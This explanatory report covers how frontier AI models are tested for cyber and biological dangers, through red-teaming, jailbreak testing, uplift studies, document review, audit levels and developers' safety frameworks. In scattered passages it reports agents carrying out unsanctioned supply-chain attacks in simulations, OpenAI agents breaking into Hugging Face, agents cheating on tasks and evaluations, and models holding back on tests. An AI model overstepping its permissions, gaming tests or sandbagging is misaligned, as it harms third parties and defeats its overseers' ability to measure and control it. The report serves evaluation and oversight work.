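# Testing frontier AI models for cyber and biological dangers: red-teaming, independent evaluation and incident reporting

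## What is tested, who tests it, and which dangers get most attention

Frontier AI testing checks the most capable general-purpose AI models for dangerous abilities, weak protections and bad behaviour, both before and after release. Developers do much of this work themselves and publish part of it in a model report (also called a system card or model card), which comes out with a new model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) says the two main uses of these reports are to give the public some evidence for a developer's safety claims and to let outsiders examine the methods behind them. Government institutes, non-profits and specialist firms also test many of the same models.

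There is no fixed list of frontier models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a study of outside scrutiny of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose performance on a broad set of ability tests is no more than a year behind the best. The threshold rises as models improve. They acknowledge that this definition misses some dangerous models, because a model with specialised training data can be dangerous in one field and still score poorly overall.

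Many of the tests concern agents, AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps on someone's behalf, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes how developers turn a model into an agent. They build a scaffold around it, software that lets the model use tools, such as web search, or split a job into parts. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of the institute's software tasks that take a person an hour or more, but by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. Agents now work for much longer than an hour. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an agent with up to 64 helper agents spent 41 hours in all on a widely used web browser and produced a working attack on the official release.

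OpenAI then had the same model write up the flaws and produce patches for them, and sent the findings to the browser's maintainers. Finding flaws is usually called a "dual-use" skill because attackers and defenders both need it and differ only in what they do next. In biology, the ability to spot why a laboratory procedure failed is useful both to a medical researcher and to someone trying to make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the developers' industry body, therefore tells firms to weigh what defenders as well as attackers gain from a model.

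This is why developers mostly put safeguards around the skill, such as trained refusals, filters, or checks on who holds an account, instead of trying to remove it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a model with two configurations that have identical parameters. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 allows more of that work and is available only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

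### Four questions that need different tests

Discussions of dangerous AI often fail to distinguish between what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, what it tends to do without being asked, and how much it helps a person. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when its safeguards do not limit it. In biology, it usually consists of exam-like questions or design problems that a computer can mark. In cybersecurity, it often consists of capture-the-flag tasks (self-contained hacking puzzles in which the model must find a hidden piece of data) or cyber ranges (simulated networks in which an agent can attempt a multi-step attack). Safeguards distort the results because a refusal gets the same score as not knowing the answer. Testers therefore use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks most of the trained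 refusals, or correct the score.

Counting refusals as correct answers can push a model's score over a warning line. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory know-how, with a warning line at 80%. The model scored 63.33%, or 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. Its real level lies somewhere between those figures, and OpenAI cautiously treated the model as over the line.

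Testers use red-teaming, in which people or programs act as adversaries, to find out whether safeguards hold. They look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help its safeguards should block. The safeguards have to be on during these tests, and readers need to know which ones were. OpenAI's own jailbreak tests on Astra measured only one of several layers, because they ran without the classifiers (separate programs that watch a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones) that surround the public product. Testers also report results in different units. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a firm that specialises in attacking AI models, gives the chance that an attack succeeds within one attempt. UK AISI has compared models by how much work its experts needed to jailbreak them. Neither figure measures what the model can do without its safeguards,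 which matters if someone later finds a jailbreak that the testers missed.

The third question is about a model's propensities. Testers give an agent an ordinary job in a simulated setting and watch whether it oversteps. In September 2026 UK AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Gray Swan runs agents through 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat to finish an ordinary task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats propensity as a necessary complement to capability, because the likelihood of harm depends on both, and warns that the science of measuring either is immature.

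Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with ordinary resources alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as the increase in a non-expert's ability that is attributable to the model. Attributing an increase to the model requires a comparison group. In one UK AISI study, non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus, some with frontier models and some with only the internet. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

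Developers often rely on expert opinion in place of such a trial. Anthropic had specialists work with a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. As the *Threshold Exceedance Framework* argues, such work can establish that a dangerous ability exists, but without a baseline it can't show whether non-experts as a population would do better with the model.

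Model reports use "red-teaming" for two different kinds of test. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists automated tests, expert red-teaming and uplift trials as the three main methods for studying misuse. In that list, "red-teaming" can mean a biologist exploring how far a model would advance a weapons plan, which gives evidence about the model's capability. Elsewhere it means an attacker trying to get past a filter, which gives evidence about safeguards.

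### Who does the testing

Developers' own teams do most of the testing. Anthropic states that it ran the majority of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. Its staff have the best access to the models, but they work for a company that wants to release them, which is the main reason for outside testing.

The field of outside evaluators is small. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised non-profits and government institutes together had a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. UK AISI was the largest they describe, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, in areas including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, safeguards and loss of control. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the standards agency NIST, has substantially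 fewer resources. The two sometimes work together, and in 2026 they jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

Among the non-profits, METR evaluates the autonomous capabilities of frontier models, sometimes in partnership with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR had between 21 and 50 staff when Brundage and colleagues counted. Apollo Research, with 15 to 20, concentrates on deception. SecureBio works on catastrophic biological risk. It tested pre-release versions of GPT-6 Astra, including a helpful-only one, and also writes tests that developers run themselves.

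Two firms, Irregular and Gray Swan, appear often in model reports. Irregular tests offensive cyber skill, and tested Astra on three sets of attack tasks. Gray Swan mainly tests safeguards and the behaviour of agents, and it runs public contests in which thousands of people try to break models for prizes. In early December 2026, its tracker contained 17 benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) and reports on 78 models. FAR.AI, which published the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), does similar work on jailbreaks. Outside evaluators mostly depend on developers for access, under contracts with confidential terms.

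### Which dangers get the most tests

Nobody publishes a full count of tests. The survey by Brundage and colleagues comes closest. It gives no numbers, but it reports that evaluators with access to non-public information concentrate on biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear and deception risks. Brundage and colleagues drew on published work and, where there was none, on their own experience. They list fraud among the misuses an auditor should cover, but not among the risks evaluators concentrate on.

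Any count has to start from public sources. The table gives three counts, one from UK AISI's list of posts and two from September 2026 model reports.

| What the count covers | Cyber | Biology | Chemistry alone | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI posts in 2026, to 26 October, by title (41 in all) | 9 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI's own named capability tests, GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic's own named capability tests, Mythos 5.1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

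The first row counts published posts by title, which is a rough guide to content. For example, a July post on models that cheat in evaluations is not counted as cyber, although the cheating took place in cyber tests. Of the nine cyber posts, seven report how well models carry out attacks, one discloses an incident during cyber testing, and one is about helping defenders. Both biology posts are about specialised biological AI tools, and neither measures how much a general chatbot would help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Most of the other 29 posts are about partnerships, testing software and the behaviour of agents.

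Biology is ahead in the other two rows, which count the separate tests a developer chose to name, but that lead is fragile. OpenAI was reporting two of its ten biology tests for the last time. The tests also differ enormously in size. Four of the ten biology tests contain 646 questions in total, while ExploitGym, one of the six cyber tests, has 869 challenges, each of which requires the model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Neither row includes work by experts or outsiders, such as the 41-hour attempt on the browser. Adding the rows together would count four tests twice, because both companies used ExploitBench and ExploitGym in cybersecurity, and in biology both used SecureBio's virology questions and a task on viral shells from the firm Dyno Therapeutics.

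So cybersecurity and biology are clearly the two most tested domains, and the public record does not settle which of them comes first.

Chemistry is usually grouped with biology and has few tests of its own. OpenAI says it puts biology first because it regards biological threats as potentially more severe, and it uses the biology results as the indicator for the whole "biological and chemical" category. The chapter on chemical and biological risk in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) examines two areas of ability, both in biology. Anthropic's evidence on chemical weapons comes from its human experts, including the three who disagreed. In these cases, a rating for "chemical and biological" capability therefore mostly reflects biology.

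Chemistry gets more attention from UK AISI and Gray Swan. UK AISI has a private set of more than 280 chemistry questions, about as many as it has for biology. Gray Swan tests safeguards against chemical and biological misuse separately, on 54 models each. The gap between the two sciences seems to lie largely in developers' capability testing.

Fraud gets far less attention than the other dangers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) assesses its model for risks from biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduces Concordia AI's monitoring platform, which tracks models from 15 developers in the same four domains. OpenAI's report on Astra mentions fraud in passing, noting that the model responds more safely than its predecessor when someone asks an agent to commit it. That finding is about refusals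 and doesn't show how capable the model would be at assisting fraud.

Governments have done a little more. UK AISI published one post on the subject in 2026, which presents a method for measuring how text-based models assist in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios. In 2025, eight countries and the European Commission took part in a joint agent-testing exercise that covered fraud.

The most likely explanation for this pattern is how developers write their safety frameworks, the published rules on which capabilities call for which protections. A framework sets thresholds, the capability levels at which a model needs stronger protection, and developers need tests to know whether a model has reached them. Using METR's tracker in April 2026, Zhang found that nearly all published frameworks set thresholds for CBRN weapons and offensive cyber capability. OpenAI's framework has categories for biology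 and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but not for fraud, and its model report has a set of tests for each category. Developers have also put the most effort into safeguards against bioweapons and offensive cybersecurity, according to the *AI Security Leaderboard*.

Two of the three counts come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also publish more than many of their competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven models in July 2025 and found more than ten biology and chemistry evaluations in the report for Claude 4 Opus, but none for DeepSeek R1.

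### Why the unpublished tests may look different

Much of the testing is never made public. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that most frontier firms now run proprietary biosecurity evaluations. UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of models' training data. Contracts often limit what evaluators may disclose. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors. They accept that some details are too dangerous to publish, but think this explains only part of the nondisclosure.

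Unpublished work is probably split between cyber and biology differently from published work. Four of OpenAI's six cyber tests are public benchmarks, while its three newest biology tests use unpublished laboratory data. If biology is the more secretive field, counting publications understates the work done on it, and the nine-to-two ratio in UK AISI's posts may reflect what the institute can safely publish more than how its staff spend their time. Its Trends Report supports that reading, with a full section on chemistry and biology that covers scientific knowledge, DNA construct design, protocol writing and laboratory troubleshooting. Cyber testers also withhold details, though often only for a limited time. For example, OpenAI did not name the browser and operating system that Astra broke into because some installations might still lack the fix.

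Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the low count on fraud. UK AISI was willing to publish its method, and a developer whose framework has no threshold for fraud has less reason to test for it. Companies may still study fraud privately, for instance when they investigate abuse of their own products, but these counts would not include that work.

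## What a review of documents can and cannot show

Document review means judging a model's safety from its developer's documents, without running the model. Most people who want to judge a frontier model have only these documents. Document review is cheap and can catch serious mistakes, but the reviewer has to rely on the developer's account of which tests it ran and how they went.

### What each document can establish

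Developers set out their promises in a safety framework, which lists the dangers they will test for, the thresholds that call for stronger protection, and what they will do if a model crosses one. These promises now have some legal force. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California's law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

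A model report shows what the developer measured, which threat each test stands for, and which safeguards the developer says are in place.

In a risk report, the developer uses such evidence to argue for a decision. One of Anthropic's risk reports covers each threat separately. Its chapter on novel chemical and biological weapons starts with a threat model (an account of who might cause harm and how), then describes what the models can currently do and what Anthropic does to reduce the risk, and ends with an overall assessment. A reader can follow the argument and look for weak steps.

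A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. For a frontier model, the developer usually argues that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had one, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Brundage and colleagues list unredacted safety cases among the internal documents that auditors should see, so the public may get only a shortened version.

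A careful reader can find flaws in a developer's reasoning by reviewing its documents. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument, in its February 2026 Risk Report, that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. The model already scored near the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so they could no longer be used to measure how capable it was. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that its argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR had some non-public material, but most of these are flaws in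 reasoning that a reader can find on paper.

Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. METR could tell from the report that the argument was weak, but it needed outside evidence to decide whether the conclusion was true.

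### How much model reports disclose

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting benchmark tests in chemistry and biology. They developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

- Threat: which danger the test is relevant to, what result would show that the model has or lacks the ability, and a sample question with an answer.
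- Construction: how many questions there are, what type they are, how the test's makers wrote the marking scheme, and who or what did the marking.
- Elicitation (the effort to bring out a model's full ability): the exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts, tools and computing budget.
- Performance: typical or best scores, the uncertainty around them, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
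- Baseline: how people do on the same test and how the testers recruited them, or another point of comparison.
- Interpretation: the overall conclusion, what would have proved it wrong, forecasts for the near future, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking, so the number that applies varies from test to test. The standard also allows a developer to leave out a dangerous detail if it shows that detail to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes a statement from that body. McCaslin and colleagues stress that they are assessing only the reporting, so a developer could score well by fully describing a poor test.

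In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, which were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two analysts scored each criterion separately. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, and the companies could comment before the scores became final.

The Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any test, even counting those it met only partly. The Claude Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, 16 were partly met by at least one of the three reports, so developers could improve a good deal by copying each other. None met the other seven. No report gave a sample question, described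 its elicitation in full, or stated concretely what would have proved its conclusion wrong.

Missing details like these can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, but o3 did better than o1 on a harder version. OpenAI had used multiple-choice questions with one correct answer each. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later ran both models on a version that required them to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

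Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When human scores from other publications are added, the model beat experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on three more. This comparison is imperfect because the experts took the harder version of the virology test.

Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for model reports from 2026, so it is unclear whether reporting on chemistry and biology has improved. The closest thing is *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a November audit of the latest reports and research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It uses five indicators to assess what developers disclose about overseeing a model by reading its written reasoning. All three now publish results on this, but Anthropic defines some of the measures differently, which makes comparison difficult. The audit relied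 on public documents and recommends repeating the work with deeper access.

### How firm the promises are

Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria are demanding for a young industry. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores can't be entirely due to unachievable criteria.

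Reviewers often can't tell whether a company has kept a vaguely worded promise. Thresholds often depend on words like "severe" with no measurable condition, and most developers use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The grades cover only what companies wrote down, so actual practice could be better or worse.

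Developers also change their promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of these frameworks and checked each important change against the developer's own account of the revision. In the eight revisions that came with such an account, a reader could not have identified 64% of the important changes from it. The figure falls to 30% without the cases where the developer mentioned the general area but not the specific change.

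Across the twelve revisions Zhu traced, 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. For example, Google DeepMind dropped the figure "2x" from a threshold about AI speeding up research, but its announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

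AI models did much of Zhu's coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. When other models coded a sample as a check, their figures were a few points lower but showed the same overall pattern. A document reviewer can compare old and new versions well, since most of them are public, and the developer's summary of changes is a poor substitute for that comparison.

It is much harder for outsiders to see whether a company follows its own rules. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that the classifiers did not run on its contractors' traffic until April 2026. For eleven months, someone with access to the system's logs could have discovered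 this exception, but an outsider who read about the safeguards had no way to do so.

### What stays out of sight

A review of documents can't show which tests the developer ran but left out. If a report contains five reassuring results, a reader can't tell whether the developer ran five tests or fifteen. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting evaluations, includes questions about this, such as whether the developer tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have sometimes tried many variants of a model on general benchmarks to score well. They say something similar could happen in future with tests of dangerous abilities, but cite no case of it.

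A second gap is that a low score alone does not show why the model did poorly. The model may lack the skill, the testers may have given it poor tools, or a safeguard may have got in the way. A run (one attempt at a task) that ended because the software crashed may get the same zero as one in which the model could not work out what to do. The transcript, which records what the model did, usually shows why a run failed. It can also contain signs that the model cheated, recognised the test or held back.

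The tested model may also differ from the released one. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers what it calls a "representative launch candidate", with OpenAI's biological filters switched off. That is a sensible way to measure ability, but readers have to trust that the candidate was representative. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits Anthropic with running the final rounds of safety tests on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

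Even an exact match may not last, because a company might add a tool, relax a filter or swap in a different classifier without changing the model itself. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes around a model that make earlier results out of date.

Documents are sometimes wrong. In the first version of its report on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic stated that it had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. It had actually trained on a mix of the public training and test sets. An outside reader would have had little chance of finding the error, which Anthropic corrected in a public changelog. The error had a limited effect because the published scores came from other puzzles that the model had not trained on.

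In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied how an auditor could catch a developer who reports false evidence. They trained 1,500 small models and simulated a developer who sometimes passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. How well the auditor could detect this depended mainly on access to the models' internal workings. These were toy models, so the result may not carry over to frontier systems, but it suggests that an auditor may not be able to tell whether records of inputs and outputs are genuine from the records alone.

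Outside evaluators can see more than the public can, but the public usually learns their findings from documents too. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, it received the unredacted text. It assessed the scope of the redactions, whether they were justified and material, and whether they balanced Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's. This helps readers because someone independent has seen the missing passages.

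Evaluators may not always be free to publish such judgments. In September 2026 the head of Anthropic said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon agreed. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were concerned that findings could reveal trade secrets.

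### A worked example

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with existing weapons. CB-2, as MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* describes it, covers a model that could replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team needs to design and deploy a new weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2, and that claim illustrates the limits of a document review.

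A reader can check much of this from documents, starting with Anthropic's assessment of the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about that model, but called it "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. So its successor may be close to the threshold.

The documents also show what kind of evidence supports the conclusion. MCNAIR found that it rests mostly on people's attempts to get help from the model. In those sessions the model failed to show good strategic judgment, produce expert-level ideas or give well-calibrated technical advice. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of was one Anthropic introduced with an earlier model in May 2026.

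| Part of the claim | What a reader can check in the documents | What only tests or transcripts could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | The scale, and how far the experts disagreed | Whether the chemistry expert who gave 0 set harder tasks, marked more strictly or used the model less skilfully |
| Poor strategic judgment | How much of the conclusion depends on it | Whether it persists with better prompts, better tools and more time |
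| Automated tests | Which tests Anthropic chose, the scores and the age of the tests | Whether the scores hold up when someone else runs them, and why individual runs failed |
| The model itself | Which version Anthropic says it tested | Whether that version has the same abilities as the released one |

The transcripts would be most useful for interpreting the expert ratings, because the same published rating can result from very different conversations with the model. Anthropic's claim would look stronger if the expert who gave 0 had asked searching questions that the other two did not think of and the model had got them wrong, and weaker if that expert had given up after a few exchanges.

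Some uncertainty would remain even with full access, because nobody can safely test whether a team could build a new weapon of mass destruction with the model's help. Testers use substitute tasks and have to judge how well those represent the work of building a real weapon.

Anthropic's claims about the same model's cyber skills are easier to check because they are about what the model can do, whereas the claim about CB-2 is about what it can't. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in its report. An evaluator with access to both models could check part of this by rerunning the public benchmarks among those tests.

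### Why tests do not settle everything either

Tests establish only a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model that fails a test may still succeed with a different setup. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make this point in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory flaw) in a cyber benchmark. Another project gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers have no principled way to know when they have found everything a model can do.

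They accept that the problem is less severe when the concern is misuse by people, because testers then only need to get more out of a model than attackers could, rather than find its absolute limit. Testers may also have advantages, such as a version without trained refusals. But those advantages disappear if the developer publishes the model's parameters or someone steals them, and testers may not be able to match a government with large resources.

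A model's failure on a test is still useful evidence, and it is much better evidence when skilled people with good tools have tried hard for weeks than when the model has failed a quick automated test. Readers therefore need to know how hard the testers tried, which is one of the things that model reports describe worst.

Scores can also overstate what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns that this can happen if testers tune their prompts and tools on the same tasks they use for the final test. A model that solves a test problem may also fail in messier real conditions.

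In the same post, the institute said the science was "too nascent" for independent tests to certify a system as safe. It also advised against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. The post dates from before February 2025 and methods have developed since, but the Singapore Consensus raised similar doubts in 2026.

Interpreting test results also requires the documents. The institute points out that nobody can turn a score into an estimate of risk without a detailed account of how the ability could lead to harm. Someone also has to decide in advance which score would be too high. A reviewer looks for that account in a risk report and for that limit in a safety framework.

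### Combining documents, tests and inside access

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that use all of these sources. Auditors would read internal documents, test models, interview staff and check records of how the company made its decisions. They would also assess the company as a whole, because a public product can be well protected while an internal model with broader permissions is not.

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

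| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions, with classifiers on or off; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; concealment |
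| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; partial access to model internals; samples of logs; safety cases; staff interviews | Careless practice; cherry-picked results; basic security failures | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
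| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade detection |

AAL-1 would leave many of the gaps in document review, since auditors at that level still largely rely on the company's statements. AAL-2 is the first level to address them directly. Its auditors would rerun a sample of the company's own tests, look for selective reporting, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use.

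Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a leading AI company, so access and skilled staff are probably bigger obstacles.

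Working inside a company does not guarantee a deep audit. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigation covered seven questions agreed in advance, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Six days is also well short of the few weeks that Brundage and colleagues expect for AAL-1.

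The four levels are still a proposal, and some of the people behind it work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more demand for audits. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues also suggest that more access does not always mean a better audit. Access was decisive for catching false evidence, but more data and computing power helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Deeper access sometimes did not improve detection of kinds of lies that the auditor had not trained on. An auditor with limited bargaining power should therefore decide which claim to check before deciding what access to ask for.

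## Arranging a round of tests: timing, access and independence

Before testing starts, someone has to decide what result would matter, when to test, which version of the model the testers get and what they may publish. The developer makes most of these decisions because most outside testing is voluntary. Each decision limits what even a skilled tester can find out.

### Thresholds for biology and cybersecurity

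Three of the most important safety frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). All three set thresholds for biological weapons, but only OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's also set them for cyberattacks. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

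The Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds are similar enough to compare side by side.

| Danger | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it | High: the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat |
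| Novel weapons | The model can replace one of the small number of world-leading specialists (hundreds, for example) whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |

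OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons measures it against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A new model can therefore cross a threshold even if it adds little to what rival models already offer. These fixed baselines also make uplift trials harder to design, because a control group with an ordinary internet connection can now use AI too.

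Neither company defines its thresholds as test scores. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed one. Company leaders make the judgment, weighing test results along with other evidence.

The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. At OpenAI, a High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them even during development. Anthropic used to promise specific protections whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI policy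 research group, says it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to leave in place promises it won't keep. But it also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

OpenAI's cyber threshold has already affected a major release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical. It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later with stronger protections, which its *Safety overview* (2026) introduces.

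For a Critical model, OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI describes a partial pause, in which it stopped some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, kept a large training run on hold until 28 August, and continued smaller runs under stricter controls. Neither of the first two posts gives a date on which OpenAI considered those safeguards and controls specified, so an outsider can't tell whether the partial pause satisfied the rule.

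OpenAI has promised to revise the framework, saying that it needs a broader approach. Some of OpenAI's rules are in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Anthropic has acted on cyber risk without having a cyber threshold. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company postponed a model to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its head, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Outsiders have no rule, written in advance, against which to check the delay or an eventual decision to release, though the delay may be as cautious as any that a formal threshold would have produced.

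Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. At these levels, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* lists three kinds of misuse that the levels cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Each level has an approach to reducing the risk and a recommended level of security. The weapons category is broader than at the other two companies, since Anthropic's weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons and OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological risks as an area for further research. In a post that it updated in April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) also announced Tracked Capability Levels, an additional type of threshold in certain domains. It says it applies some protections before a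 model reaches a critical level.

### What starts a new round of tests

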